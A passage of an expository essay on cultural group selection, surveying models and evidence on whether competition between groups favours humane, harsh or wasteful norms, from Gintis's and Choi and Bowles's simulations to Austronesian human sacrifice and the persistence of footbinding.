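Price's equation applies to any trait, not only to those like speech that benefit everyone in the band. Henrich remarks that one could use it to track the frequency of hydrogen atoms in a cluster of galaxies. If a cruel custom is associated with faster growth, its covariance with growth is positive, just as it would be for a kind custom.

### Three groups with stable norms

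Suppose three equally large groups live in the same region. In the humane group, people choose whom and when to marry, and the group feeds those who cannot work. In the harsh group, parents marry their daughters off at fifteen, and overseers whip anyone who works slowly. The wasteful group burns its timber in bonfires. Each norm is stable, nobody moves between groups, and nobody copies another group. Each generation, the humane group grows by 2%, the harsh group grows by 5%, and the wasteful group shrinks by 2%.

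| Norm | Growth per generation | Share at the start | After 5 generations | After 50 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humane | 1.02 | 33.3% | 33.6% | 18.5% | 5.2% |
| Harsh | 1.05 | 33.3% | 38.9% | 79.0% | 94.7% |
| Wasteful | 0.98 | 33.3% | 27.5% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

The humane group's share of the population rises slightly at first, while the wasteful group is still large enough to hold down the average growth rate. Its share falls once the harsh group makes up more of the population. The humane group never shrinks in absolute numbers, but after 50 generations it is 2.7 times its starting size, while the harsh group is 11.5 times its own.

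If the first two growth rates are swapped, the humane group has 79% of the population after 50 generations and the harsh group has 18.5%. The humane group might grow faster because people it feeds through an illness recover and go back to work, while girls in the harsh group often die in childbirth. The wasteful group has 2.5% either way.

The calculation uses only growth rates, so it gives a reason to expect wasteful norms to become rare, but not to expect humane norms to beat harsh ones. That would require showing that treating people well makes groups grow faster than the available alternatives do. Treating people well may often speed growth, but the humane group in the table also grows and still loses most of its share.

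Migration can change the result. With the original growth rates, suppose 2% of the harsh group's members leave each generation, join the humane group and adopt its norm. After 50 generations, the humane group has about 58% of the population, the harsh group 39% and the wasteful group 3%. A small flow is enough because it adds to one group what it takes from the other, and the newcomers' descendants multiply. But migration helps only if people in the harsh group can leave and the humane group lets them in.

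A norm's success therefore depends on how groups compete as well as on the norm. When groups compete by growing, norms spread if they lead people to raise more surviving children. When groups compete by fighting, norms spread if they help to win wars, which Henrich says might include beliefs about heroism, patriotism and "the villainy of foreigners". When people imitate neighbouring groups, they copy whatever seems to have made those groups prosperous. They may look mainly at the neighbours' most successful members, and influential people often decide what the rest of a group adopts. Migration favours norms that appeal to people who are able to move. It depends more directly than the other three processes on how it feels to live under a norm, but people who cannot leave have little influence on it.

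### Gintis's model

Gintis (2003), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Altruism*, accepts that a group can sustain a harmful norm but argues that competition between groups will remove it. This is the most detailed reply to the result that punishment can stabilise anything, although in his account norms are sustained mainly by conscience rather than punishment. People who have internalised a norm follow it for its own sake and feel guilt or shame if they break it.

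Gintis begins with a gene that allows people to internalise norms. The gene slightly lowers fitness, meaning the number of surviving offspring, because the mental capacity it provides takes resources to develop and use. He adds a norm, such as working steadily or keeping clean, that raises the fitness of anyone who follows it. In his simulations, the gene lowers fitness by 5% and the norm raises it by 30%. A person with both has 0.95 × 1.3 = 1.235 times the fitness of a person with neither, so the gene can persist once it is common. People without the gene could imitate the useful behaviour, but Gintis assumes that they don't care to, because people pursue what they value, which may not be what would leave them the most descendants.

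Next he adds an altruistic norm, which lowers a follower's fitness by a fraction *s*. People who can internalise norms pick up this one in the same way as the useful one because, as he puts it, norms do not come with labels. The altruistic norm "hitchhikes" on the general usefulness of learning norms, an idea he takes from the economist Herbert Simon. Children learn norms from their parents, and some of those who don't will learn them from the rest of society through schools, rituals and gossip. The strength of this wider teaching is γ, which lies between 0 and 1, and the altruistic norm is stable if γ is greater than *s*.

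People also notice what pays. Gintis therefore lets them switch to the behaviour of others who are doing better, with a strength α. The norm remains stable if

α < (γ − *s*) / (1 − γ).

If γ is 0.3 and the norm lowers fitness by 5%, the right-hand side is 0.25/0.7, or about 0.36. A more demanding norm lowers this limit. Gintis suggests this is why no society has lasted long on the rule that people should contribute according to their ability and take according to their needs, because those who ignore it gain too much. Altruistic norms are probably easier to instil if they resemble behaviour that usually benefits the individual, such as telling the truth.

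Neither condition includes the norm's effect on the group, which also cancelled out for the villagers. Gintis concludes, as Boyd and Richerson do, that once people can internalise norms, nothing inside a group prevents them from internalising harmful ones.

Gintis simulated 256 groups on a grid, each starting with 100 members. He gave each group its own norm, which lowered the fitness of those who followed it, and drew the norm's effect on the group at random from between −1 and 1. If everyone in a group followed a norm with an effect of 0.5, it added 0.5 to each member's fitness, and if half of them did, it added 0.25. In each round, typically 5% of each group moved to a neighbouring group, dropping their old norm but not immediately adopting the new one, which made these norms harder to sustain. Groups competed in the last step, when a copy of another group, chosen at random, replaced any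 group that had become too small.

The simulations always settled within 100 rounds. By then, more than 85% of people followed their group's costly norm, compared with 10% at the start. The average effect of these norms had risen from about zero to more than 0.9, and no group with a harmful norm survived. Groups with helpful norms grew while groups with harmful ones shrank, a process that did not require conquest.

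In Gintis's model, a harmful norm is one that lowers the fitness of the group's members. Every member of a group receives the same benefit or harm from its norm, so the simulation cannot include a norm that helps some members at the expense of others. Suppose 80 members of a group of 100 force the other 20 to work for them. Each of the 80 gains 0.5 and each of the 20 loses 0.8, so the average effect is (40 − 16)/100 = 0.24. The model could represent this norm only as a gain of 0.24 for everyone, so the norm would qualify as good for the group. It would then outlast every norm with a smaller average effect, including one that gave each of the 100 members a gain of 0.2.

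The simulations therefore give a reason to expect competition to remove norms that damage the group, including cruel ones. Cruelty is often wasteful, as when a group kills its best farmers for witchcraft and then has less to eat. But competition in the simulations also removed helpful norms, leaving only those with the largest benefits. A humane norm with an effect of 0.5 would have disappeared along with the harmful ones if harsher groups had norms with an effect of 0.9.

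The norms in Gintis's simulations also had very large effects. A norm with an effect of −1 could wipe out a group in a few generations. By contrast, the wasteful group in the earlier example loses only 2% per generation and still has 2.5% of the population after 50 generations. Real harmful norms with small or delayed effects might last much longer than the simulated ones.

Competition changed the people in the simulations as well as their norms. The average strength of teaching outside the family (γ) rose from 30% to at least 45%, and the average tendency to copy whoever was doing better (α) fell from 25% to 9%. Copying successful people helped the individuals who did it but weakened norms that helped their groups, so competition favoured groups whose members learned norms readily and seldom abandoned them for personal advantage. These traits are useful when the norms are good, but they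 would also make people easier to teach a cruel norm and slower to give it up.

### How strong the competition has to be

In the 2003 simulations by Boyd and his co-authors, occasional clashes between groups kept punishers from dying out. Cooney (2024), in *Exploring the Evolution of Altruistic Punishment with a PDE Model*, found a formula for how much competition between groups is needed to keep punishers from dying out. His model has a very large number of very large groups, each with some free riders and some people who both cooperate and punish. Within each group, whichever kind is doing better becomes more common. Groups clash much as in the earlier simulations, and a group's chance of winning rises with its share of punishers. If punishers make up 80% of one group and 30% of the other, the first group wins three times out of four.

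As in the village, *c* is the cost of cooperating and *p* the full penalty for free riding. Let *q* be what a punisher spends on being ready to punish, for example by keeping watch, even if nobody offends. If *p* is less than *c* + *q*, a free rider does better than a punisher even in a group where everyone else punishes. Punishers then last only if the strength of competition between groups, relative to the pace of change inside them, exceeds

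λ* = θ × (*c* + *q* − *p*).

The expression in brackets is the advantage a lone free rider has among punishers. The number θ is larger when fewer groups start out made up almost entirely of punishers. For example, one group in a hundred might begin with more than 99% punishers if θ is 1, and one in ten thousand if θ is 2.

With *c* = 1, *q* = 0.2 and *p* = 0.5, a free rider's advantage is 0.7. The threshold is 0.7 if θ is 1 and 1.4 if θ is 2. If the strength of competition is 2.8, punishers eventually make up 75% of the population when θ is 1 and 50% when θ is 2. Heavier penalties and stronger competition can therefore substitute for each other. The outcome also depends on whether groups with nearly universal cooperation existed at the start.

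Once *p* exceeds *c* + *q*, punishment can maintain the norm by itself and the threshold disappears. Any competition between groups, however weak, will then raise the share of punishers to 100%, provided that some groups start with enough of them. If *p* is 2.4, the other numbers stay the same, and punishers lose nothing extra for each offence they punish, those groups must start with more than half. This makes precise the idea that competition selects among stable norms, but only for the very long run, and weak competition may take a very long time.

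The formula leaves out people who cooperate but never punish. When Cooney added them in numerical simulations, the population did about as well as the simpler model predicts.

In another version of the model, a group's chance of winning depends on its members' average payoff. Cooney found that having more punishers does not always make the population better off. When he raised a punisher's loss per free rider punished from 0.1 to 4, the population ended up with more punishers and a lower average payoff. Each penalty lowers the payoffs of both the punisher and the person punished, and those losses can exceed the gains from the extra cooperation. Competition between groups may therefore lower people's average payoff even where it makes them more cooperative.

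### How long it takes

In 1995 Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson used records of warfare in New Guinea to estimate how fast competition between groups could spread a custom. Among the peoples they studied, between 1.6% and 31.3% of groups went extinct per generation, with a median of 16.7%. For the clans of the Mae Enga, a highland people, the figure was 18% every 25 years. Typically a clan lost a war to a neighbour and most of its members scattered to relatives in other clans, so extinction seldom meant that everyone died. The researchers calculated that, at such rates, a custom that helped its group would take 500 to 1,000 years to spread to all groups.

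That is 20 to 40 generations, long enough for many people to live and die under a ruinous norm before competition removes it. Even this estimate may be too fast. Turchin objects in *The New Guinea Puzzle* that the groups which die out so often are clans, while whole peoples with their own language and culture hardly ever do. New Guinea has more than 1,000 languages, which suggests that few peoples have displaced others. By one estimate, war killed 35% of Mae Enga men, but most of the fighting was between clans of the same people. If those clans shared the same norms, the covariance in Price's equation would be close to zero, because the winners and losers would have hardly differed.

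Turchin attributes this to terrain, because mountains and thick forest keep wars small. On the open Eurasian steppe, speakers of Iranian languages, then of Turkic and Mongolic ones, and later Russians spread over thousands of kilometres. The amount of fighting is therefore a poor guide to the strength of cultural group selection. Fighting contributes to this selection only when the groups have different norms and the winners' norms spread.

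Both conditions held when the Nuer expanded at the Dinka's expense for about a century from 1820. They drove off or killed many Dinka and captured and absorbed others. Henrich expects imitation of prosperous neighbours to take a similar time, decades or centuries, without requiring war. He thinks the slowest process is probably one group outgrowing another. Early farmers took millennia to displace hunter-gatherers by outnumbering them.

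More general evidence also suggests that groups pass on their institutions for long enough to make selection possible. Guglielmino and colleagues compared 47 cultural traits in 277 African societies and found that family and kinship customs often followed language groups, as expected if descendants had kept their ancestors' customs. In Austronesian societies, which stretch from Madagascar to Polynesia, political organisation has usually become more complex in small steps. Currie and Mace found that political complexity predicted the size of the area a language covers better than any other factor they tested.

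Cultural group selection requires such long inheritance, but inheritance alone doesn't show that competition between groups selected the inherited customs. People may keep a family custom for centuries because it suits them. The connection between political complexity and territory is more direct evidence, although a people that spread for other reasons might also have needed more complex government. If complexity did help peoples to expand, competition rewarded the ability to organise large numbers of people. Chiefs and officials can use that ability to store grain against famine or to collect tribute.

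### Cooperation without group selection

Cooperation may not need competition between groups if punishing free riders benefits the punisher, as *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* argues. In its simulations, each person belonged to a group of 5 to 25 people and had two inherited tendencies, one to cooperate and one to punish free riders. A cooperator lost 1 unit and gave every member of the group between 0.2 and 1 unit. A punisher lost 1 unit and the free rider lost only 0.9, so nobody could get ahead just by hurting rivals. But people remembered who had punished them, and from then on they cooperated whenever that person was in their group.

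A little punishment was enough to sustain high levels of cooperation. In groups of 25, each person punished only about one free rider in ten, but there were so many people that a free rider had roughly a 90% chance of being punished by at least one of them. Cooperation reached almost 95% in some of these groups. In another run, with groups of five, people came to punish about 20% of free riders and to cooperate voluntarily about 90% of the time. When the researchers removed the memory of past punishments, so that punishing someone no longer made that person cooperate later, both punishment and cooperation almost disappeared.

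These results weaken any argument that human cooperation must have come from competition between groups. They are weaker evidence about which norms win, because the simulated people could not punish cooperators and cooperation always produced something of value to the whole group, so bonfires and other ruinous norms could not arise. A group of 25 is also far smaller than a Nuer war party. Henrich argues that individual advantage does not explain cooperation among thousands of strangers, or why neighbouring peoples in the same environment cooperate in different things. Some build houses together but do not fight together, while their neighbours do the reverse.

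Both explanations may be right for groups of different sizes. But if individual advantage explains cooperation in small groups, their members don't need to care about one another, just as groups don't need to care about their members to win. In the simulations, everyone received an equal share of what the group produced, so people punished into working also benefited. Someone who could keep most of the output would have even more to gain by making others work.

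## How cooperative groups treat outsiders and subordinates

Parochial altruism combines sacrifice for one's own group with hostility to other groups, as when villagers who share every harvest equally raid the next village for cattle. It is an evolutionary puzzle because both behaviours put the individual at a disadvantage. People who give food to neighbours have less for themselves, and people who pick fights with foreigners lose chances to trade and may die. Darwin suspected that war could make such behaviour advantageous, and the economists Choi and Bowles tested this idea with a simulation in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007).

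### Four types of people

Everyone in the simulation inherits two traits. The first determines whether they make sacrifices to benefit their own group (altruists) or not (non-altruists). The second determines whether they are hostile to other groups (parochial) or willing to deal with them (tolerant).

| | Tolerant | Parochial |
|---|---|---|
| **Altruist** | Contributes to the group and trades with outsiders, but does not fight | Contributes to the group and fights for it |
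| **Non-altruist** | Contributes nothing and trades with outsiders | Contributes nothing, refuses to trade, and leaves the fighting to others |

The model has 20 groups of 26 adults each. An altruist loses 0.01 to produce 0.02, which all 26 members share, so the altruist gets back less than 0.001. When two groups meet peacefully, each tolerant person gains 0.001 for every tolerant person in the other group, up to 0.026. Parochial people gain nothing. So in peacetime, tolerant non-altruists do best, whatever everyone else does.

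The chance of a peaceful meeting is the share of tolerant people in one group multiplied by the share in the other. Under this rule, a parochial minority can make meetings hostile out of proportion to its size. If a fifth of each group is parochial, 36% of meetings are hostile.

*Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* gives the step-by-step rules for a model in which only parochial altruists fight. The chance that a hostile meeting leads to war equals the difference between the two groups' shares of fighters, so evenly matched groups don't go to war. If 60% of one group and 40% of another are fighters, a hostile meeting between them leads to war 20% of the time. The stronger group wins 60% of these wars, and the rest are draws. Each fighter on either side has a 14% chance of dying, and if the stronger group wins, half of the losing group's survivors die too.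 With 100 people in each group, a win would leave about 53 dead among the losers and 8 among the winners. The winners' children then take all the empty places, including those in the losing group's territory.

Neither altruism nor parochialism does well alone. A tolerant altruist makes sacrifices for the common good but wins no territory. A parochial non-altruist gives up trade and provokes quarrels that others have to settle. People with both traits are fighters, and a group with many fighters can replace its neighbours. Yet each fighter would expect to leave more descendants as one of the other types, even though the group would then be more likely to lose. Fighters spread because the benefits of victory go mostly to other fighters. Evenly matched groups avoid war, so the losing groups usually contain more of the other three types than the winning groups do.

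Choi and Bowles started with a population of tolerant non-altruists and ran the simulation for 50,000 generations, with occasional mutations and a quarter of each group moving every generation. The population spent most of its time near one of two states.

| | Peaceful state | Warlike state |
|---|---|---|
| Altruists | about 15% | about 85% |
| Parochial people | about 15% | about 85% |
| Average share who are both | 4% | two-thirds |
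| Hostile meetings | 24% | three-quarters |

Switches between the two states were rare but could take fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. Larger groups and more migration made parochial altruists less common, because both changes made the groups more alike.

Tolerant altruists, the type closest to having humane values, are uncommon in both states. Most people are either generous and warlike or peaceful and selfish. This is partly because Choi and Bowles kept the size of each group fixed to isolate the effect of war, so a group that produced more and traded with everyone could not grow faster than the others. The humane group in the earlier example of three groups grew by 2% per generation, but in their simulation it could have expanded only by conquest.

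García and van den Bergh (2011), in *Evolution of Parochial Altruism by Multilevel Selection*, also found that selection between groups can favour people who help only insiders. To see why, suppose that helping someone takes 1 point from the helper and gives the recipient 3, and that each person meets one insider and one outsider. If both groups help everybody, each person ends up with 4 points. If one group stops helping outsiders, its members get 5 and the other group's members get 1. If both stop, everyone gets 2. The groups therefore face a prisoner's dilemma with each other, which cooperation within each group does not solve.

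In simulations where agents can see who belongs to which group, ethnocentric agents outcompete those that cooperate with everyone. But this can change if agents have other dealings across group boundaries. For example, *Cooperative Intergroup Mating Can Overcome Ethnocentrism in Diverse Populations* (2015) proposes that finding mates in other groups can reverse the advantage.

### How common was war among early foragers?

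In the simulation's warlike state, 3.6% of the population died in war each generation. Choi and Bowles cite an estimate for early humans, based on archaeology and studies of recent foragers, that is more than three times as high. Bowles (2009) later estimated that war caused about 14% of adult deaths, on average, in the societies he surveyed.

Other anthropologists think this picture is too violent. Fry and Söderberg (2013), in *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands and Implications for the Origins of War*, examined 148 killings in 21 societies of mobile foragers. More than half had a single killer, and most arose from personal quarrels, family disputes, accidents or executions within the group. Nearly half of the killings came from one society, the Tiwi of northern Australia. Bowles had also included more settled peoples, whose stores and fishing grounds gave them more to fight over.

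The skeletal evidence is also inconclusive. Many of the people buried in a cemetery more than 13,000 years old at Jebel Sahaba in Sudan had wounds from weapons, and some had survived earlier attacks. Older evidence of group fighting is scarce, but few older skeletons have been found, and a spear through the stomach may leave no mark on bone. A reviewer in *Two Book Reviews of A Cooperative Species* remarks that researchers can observe only the outcome of this evolution, not the process.

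The simulation's result would still hold if the estimate of war deaths that Choi and Bowles cite were three times too high. But the number of deaths matters less than whether groups with many fighters replace groups with few, because war spreads parochial altruism only when that happens. Heavy killing between groups with similar customs, as with the Mae Enga clans, would change very little.

Researchers also disagree about what the model describes. Choi and Bowles present the two traits as genetic, though they say that teaching can redirect or override hostility to outsiders and that there is no evidence such genes exist. Most scholars now find the genetic version implausible, according to *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* (Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues, 2025). The traits might instead be attitudes learned within a lifetime or over a few generations. Cooperation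 may also have had a more peaceful origin. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* mentions two rival theories, in which people came to cooperate because they raised children together or because they needed one another to find food. If either is right, hostility to outsiders may often accompany cooperation without having been necessary for it.

### Favouring one's own group

People favour their own group almost everywhere researchers have looked. In *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021) asked 18,411 people how much of 10 units they would pass to a partner, who would receive double. Each person made 12 decisions, with partners who were compatriots, foreigners or of unknown nationality. In all 42 countries people gave more to compatriots on average, and the difference was statistically significant in 39. It was small,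 about a fifth of a standard deviation, and for most participants the money was imaginary. The difference was no larger when people expected their choices to become public, and neither the rule of law nor religion predicted where it was larger.

Giving less to foreigners does not imply wanting to harm them, and this game offered no way to do harm. In a later experiment that did, Romano, Gross and De Dreu (2024), in *The nasty neighbor effect in humans*, paired people from 51 countries as attackers and defenders with 10 units each. Both could spend units on the contest, and an attacker who spent more than the defender took whatever the defender had kept. People spent more on both attack and defence when the opponent came from their own country, although the researchers had expected them to treat compatriots less aggressively. In a British sample, people entrusted more money to compatriots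 than to foreigners, but also spent more on attacking compatriots.

In these contests, individuals competed over a few minutes' wages, so the results are weak evidence about war. But they show that generosity towards insiders and aggression towards outsiders need not go together, even in the same person.

Böhm and colleagues separated altruism from parochialism more carefully. They measured altruism by asking people to divide money between themselves and a member of their own group, and parochialism by asking the same people to divide money between an insider and an outsider, with nothing for themselves. In one study, 193 fans of two rival German football clubs, Borussia Dortmund and Schalke 04, could give up money to help their own side at the other side's expense. Fans who were more altruistic gave more, and so did fans who were more parochial. Altruism therefore made the conflict worse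 when the only way to help one's own side was to hurt the other.

A second study, of 425 American Democrats and Republicans, added an option to help one's own side without hurting anyone. People who were both altruistic and even-handed were especially likely to choose it. The harm that loyal people do to outsiders may depend a good deal on whether they have a harmless way to help their own side.

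The same data contain some of the best evidence that cooperation and humane values go together. In the German and American samples, more altruistic people tended to be less parochial, with correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.6. Across all five studies, the most common combination, at 43% of the measurements, was being generous and treating insiders and outsiders alike. Such tolerant altruists hardly appear in the simulation. But most of these participants were students, football fans or online volunteers in rich countries at peace. Among the Nyangatom, herders in Ethiopia who often fight their neighbours, there was no such correlation, and 100 of the 111 participants moderately favoured their own people over a hostile group.

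An eye-tracking experiment seems to contradict this. In *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025) sorted 1,850 people into teams using a colour-identification task and had the teams compete for a bonus. Participants then chose repeatedly between keeping more money and giving up a little so that another player would get much more. The odds of a generous choice were more than four times as high when the other player was on the same team. More generous people also discriminated more between the teams, although this pattern reversed in some countries.

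The contradiction may come from the method. Somebody who gives nothing to anyone cannot give less to outsiders, so a selfish person will seem impartial. Böhm and colleagues identify this problem in earlier research, so they asked participants to divide money in which they had no stake. Generous people in the 20 countries may have discriminated more only because they gave enough for a difference to show.

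Fear may do more than attachment to one's own group to make people harm outsiders. In the experiments in *Parochial reciprocity*, people who valued their own group more were no more likely to harm the other group. Those who did harm it expected an attack, and they struck first only when the other group was able to attack. Perceived conflict also affects how people treat outsiders beyond such games. In *Cross-national social preferences across 25 nations*, Clemens, Orifici and colleagues had 6,182 people divide real money with foreigners. Participants were less generous towards nations they saw as being in conflict with their own, and people from wealthy countries were especially generous towards people from poorer ones.

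### How inequality becomes stable

Subordinates belong to the group, so competition between groups gives their rulers some reason to keep them alive and working, but not necessarily to treat them as equals. Henrich and Boyd (2008), in *Division of Labor, Economic Specialization, and the Evolution of Social Stratification*, showed how lasting inequality can arise even among people who start out equal and copy whoever earns more.

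A simplified version of their model has two villages, one on a hill and one in a valley. Each hill villager works with a valley villager. Two smiths produce no surplus together, and neither do two charcoal burners. A smith and a charcoal burner produce a surplus of 10, of which the smith gets 8 and the burner 2.

At first, 80% of people in both villages are smiths. A smith finds a burner as a partner a fifth of the time and so earns 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 on average. A burner finds a smith four-fifths of the time and earns 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, so nobody has a reason to change jobs. Then, by chance, the share of smiths on the hill rises to 85%. In the valley, burning charcoal now pays 1.7 and smithing pays 1.2, so valley people take up burning. That makes smithing pay better on the hill, and the difference between the villages grows until all the smiths live in one and all the burners in the other.

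| | Mixed villages | Separate villages |
|---|---|---|
| Average hill villager | 1.6 | 8 |
| Average valley villager | 1.6 | 2 |
| Average of both | 1.6 | 5 |

A valley villager who took up smithing would now earn nothing, because every available partner is also a smith. Valley people stay poor even though they are no less skilled and nobody is coercing them.

This arrangement breaks down if valley people often copy successful people on the hill. Henrich and Boyd therefore expect inequality to last longer where the two groups seldom learn from each other, for example because custom forbids them to marry or eat together. They also expect it to last longer when the surplus is larger and when people pay more attention to economic success in deciding whom to copy. More surprisingly, they expect it to last longer when the surplus is divided *less* unequally, because a burner who gets 4 has more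 to lose by changing jobs than one who gets 2.

Competition between groups can spread stratification once some societies have it. A society that produces 5 units per person can feed more children and soldiers than one that produces 1.6, and its neighbours may imitate it.

The valley people have gained too, from 1.6 to 2, but the two villages would produce just as much if they divided the surplus equally or exchanged jobs every year. If societies compete only on how much they produce, competition doesn't favour the fairer arrangement. In this example, it explains why specialisation spreads, but who ends up on the hill is a matter of chance.

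The model also leaves out force. Vilela Mendes and Aguirre (2009), in *Cooperation, punishment, emergence of government and the tragedy of authorities*, added it by including authorities, who punish shirkers but produce nothing. In a small group, ordinary members could keep shirkers in check. As the group grew, they found it harder to watch one another, shirking spread and the group collapsed. Authorities prevented this as long as they made up no more than a fifth of the population. Without that limit, they multiplied because they shared in the product and soon had hardly anyone left to punish. Eventually too few people were producing anything, and the group collapsed. It also collapsed when the authorities stayed few but each took a growing share.

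Competition between groups should remove those whose rulers take so much that the group falls apart. But rulers can take a great deal before that happens, and a group with greedy rulers may still beat one with no authorities.

### Human sacrifice and social class

The best-known historical evidence on how groups control subordinates comes from the Austronesian peoples. *Ritual Human Sacrifice Promoted and Sustained the Evolution of Stratified Societies* (Watts, Sheehan and colleagues, 2016) studied 93 traditional Austronesian cultures. In 40 of them, people ritually killed others to please or placate gods or spirits. Priests and chiefs usually ordered the killing, and the victims were usually of low status, such as slaves. Methods included strangling, drowning and crushing the victim under a newly built canoe.

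Watts and colleagues called a culture egalitarian if children did not inherit differences in wealth and rank. They called it moderately stratified if these differences were inherited but people could rise or fall within a lifetime, and highly stratified if the differences were inherited and people had little chance of rising or falling.

| | Cultures | With human sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 20 | 5 (25%) |
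| Moderately stratified | 46 | 17 (37%) |
| Highly stratified | 27 | 18 (67%) |

These figures alone cannot show which came first. Neighbouring cultures may also share both customs because they inherited them from the same ancestors, and would then not be independent cases. Watts and colleagues therefore placed the cultures on family trees built from their languages and estimated how often cultures must have gained or lost each custom along the branches to produce the observed pattern. In one set of models, sacrifice and stratification changed independently. In a second set, having one custom could alter the chance of gaining or losing the other.

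The second set fitted better. Unequal cultures that practised sacrifice were less likely to become egalitarian again, and sacrifice made a shift to rigid, inherited classes more likely. Watts and colleagues conclude that sacrifice helped the powerful keep control by terrifying everyone else and presenting their authority as the will of the gods.

The order of events is inferred from the language trees, since nobody recorded most of these changes. The method works best if customs pass down with languages, but islanders also borrowed customs from people who spoke other languages. Missionaries and colonial officials wrote many of the original descriptions, and some had reasons to exaggerate. The coding does not distinguish a culture that killed one captive in a generation from one that killed dozens every year. The trees account for shared ancestry, which a simple comparison would not, but a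 third factor, such as frequent war, could have encouraged both sacrifice and rigid classes.

The study links sacrifice to the survival of class systems. Its most important limitation for the argument about competition is that it does not test whether groups with sacrifice grew faster or defeated their neighbours. Chiefs could have kept their position through a custom that helped the whole group, had no effect on it or slowly weakened it.

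### Norms that serve the powerful

Some anthropologists think many norms survive through what Singh, Wrangham and Glowacki (2017) call self-interested enforcement. Their paper *Self-Interest and the Design of Rules* argues that people press for rules that benefit themselves, and that the rules a society ends up with reflect how well each side can enforce its wishes.

As in the village with the ditch, people comply when the penalty they expect is greater than the burden of complying. Suppose a fifth of the villagers want part of everyone else's harvest, and giving it up is a burden of 1 for each person. If an offender would lose 4 when the whole village punishes, a fifth of the village can impose a penalty of only 0.8, so the others refuse. If that fifth owns all the weapons and can punish ten times as heavily, the penalty is 8, so the others comply.

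The same theory can explain helpful norms. Nearly everyone wants to be safe from theft, so where people are about equally strong, they will support a rule against it even without competition between groups. Singh and colleagues therefore do not claim that rules are always exploitative. In their account, the balance of power within a group can slow or speed up cultural group selection. For example, clear irrigation ditches help a group against its rivals, and a chief who takes a share of the crops has much more reason to maintain them than one who lives by selling captives.

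Cofnas (2018), in *Power in Cultural Evolution and the Spread of Prosocial Norms*, argues that standard models of cultural evolution pay too little attention to power. These models mostly describe people choosing whom to copy. When a ruler imposes a practice by force, or believers accept one because a religious leader tells them to, its spread depends little on whom people choose to copy.

Cofnas illustrates this with an experiment by Gürerk and co-authors. Over 30 rounds, players could choose between a group that allowed fines and one that did not. Most began in the group without fines, but contributions there collapsed, and nearly everyone moved to the group with fines. Henrich described the result as cultural group selection in action. Cofnas replies that foragers could rarely choose their group so freely, and that some regarded the threat of expulsion as a death sentence. Anyone in the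 experiment could fine anyone else, but in real life the weak usually cannot punish the strong. The players also had no chance to meet and agree on rules. In experiments by Elinor Ostrom and co-authors, groups that could talk before playing quickly agreed to penalise cheats and did very well.

Cofnas, however, argues that early morality served the common good because the majority held power. Drawing on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, he claims that majority coalitions controlled human bands from at least the early Middle Palaeolithic, several hundred thousand years ago. They punished bullies and deliberately shaped norms to benefit the group. If so, those bands had fairly good norms more because no one was strong enough to impose bad ones than because bands with bad norms died out. But a majority can still mistreat a minority or neighbouring bands. Also, most of what anthropologists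 know about such coalitions comes from recent foragers.

Explanations based on power and on benefit to the group often predict the same norms, and Watts's results fit both. Their predictions differ when rulers lose power. A norm that survives because it helps the group should not disappear for long after a revolt that leaves the group's circumstances unchanged, whereas one that survives because it helps the chiefs should end when they can no longer enforce it. Both explanations can also apply to the same norm. Rulers can introduce a custom for their own benefit, and competition between groups can later determine whether it lasts.

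### Why the largest societies gave up sacrifice

Human sacrifice disappeared from most large societies. Turchin and other researchers have compiled Seshat, a databank that records the size, government, warfare and rituals of hundreds of past societies. In their data, human sacrifice was common in chiefdoms and early states but rare in the largest later empires. Most of the Austronesian societies that Watts studied were far smaller than these empires, so the two sets of findings are compatible. Sacrifice may have helped leaders control societies of thousands of people but become useless, or even dangerous to them, in societies of millions.

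In *Ultrasociety* (2015), Turchin attributes the change to competition between states. He argues that early states were often brutally unequal, and that war eventually favoured those that treated their subjects less harshly, because people who live in terror of their rulers make poor soldiers and may welcome an invader. If he is right, this strongly supports the view that competition between groups can bring more humane treatment, because the better treatment extends to the people with the least power.

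But the largest empires also tend to be the most recent. By the time they arose, rulers had tax officials, standing armies and written laws, and could keep order without human sacrifice. Religions that condemned the practice had also spread, sometimes by conquest but also through merchants and missionaries. Larger states could therefore have been less likely to practice sacrifice even if no state ever lost a war because of it. To show that competition was responsible, researchers would need evidence that states that kept the practice fared worse than similar states that had given it up.

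Individual cases do not show this consistently. In both Rome and Hawaii, the victors gave up human sacrifice only after they had won. In 216 BC, after Hannibal destroyed a Roman army at Cannae, the Romans buried two Gauls and two Greeks alive. They went on to defeat Carthage, and the Senate did not ban human sacrifice until 97 BC, when Rome already dominated the Mediterranean. In Hawaii, Kamehameha had a rival chief sacrificed at a new temple in 1791 and ruled all the islands by 1810. His successor abolished the old religion in 1819.

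The Aztecs seem to fit Turchin's argument better. They sacrificed captives on a large scale, and many of their neighbours joined the Spanish against them. But the most important of these allies, the Tlaxcalans, also practised human sacrifice, and smallpox killed a large part of the Aztec population during the war. These few cases suggest that some rulers abandoned sacrifice because they were secure enough to do without it, but they cannot refute a pattern across hundreds of societies.

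The end of human sacrifice did not mean that rulers had begun to value the people they used to kill. Rome still depended on slaves after banning the practice in 97 BC. After defeating a slave revolt led by Spartacus, the Romans crucified about 6,000 of the survivors along the road from Capua to Rome.

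## How norms become locked in and how they end

The Roman Senate and a king of Hawaii ended human sacrifice by decree, but other harmful customs have outlived the laws against them. In 1665 the Manchu rulers of China outlawed footbinding, the crippling of young girls' feet with tight bandages. The ban failed despite harsh penalties. Families, including some who thought the custom useless, went on binding their daughters' feet for more than two centuries.

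People who keep up a custom they think useless may be following a convention, a norm that each person does best to follow as long as the others do. Driving on the left, as people do in Pakistan, is a convention that needs little enforcement. Mackie (1996) reports in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* that a religious party there once told the pious to drive on the right, but withdrew the instruction within two weeks, after several serious accidents.

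### Two conventions, one worse for everyone

Suppose the men of a village go to market every week, and each decides whether to carry a weapon. Two unarmed men trade at ease and gain 5 each. An armed man is wary of everyone and gains 3 no matter whom he meets. An unarmed man who meets an armed one gains nothing.

| | The other man is unarmed | The other man is armed |
|---|---|---|
| **Going unarmed** | 5 | 0 |
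| **Going armed** | 3 | 3 |

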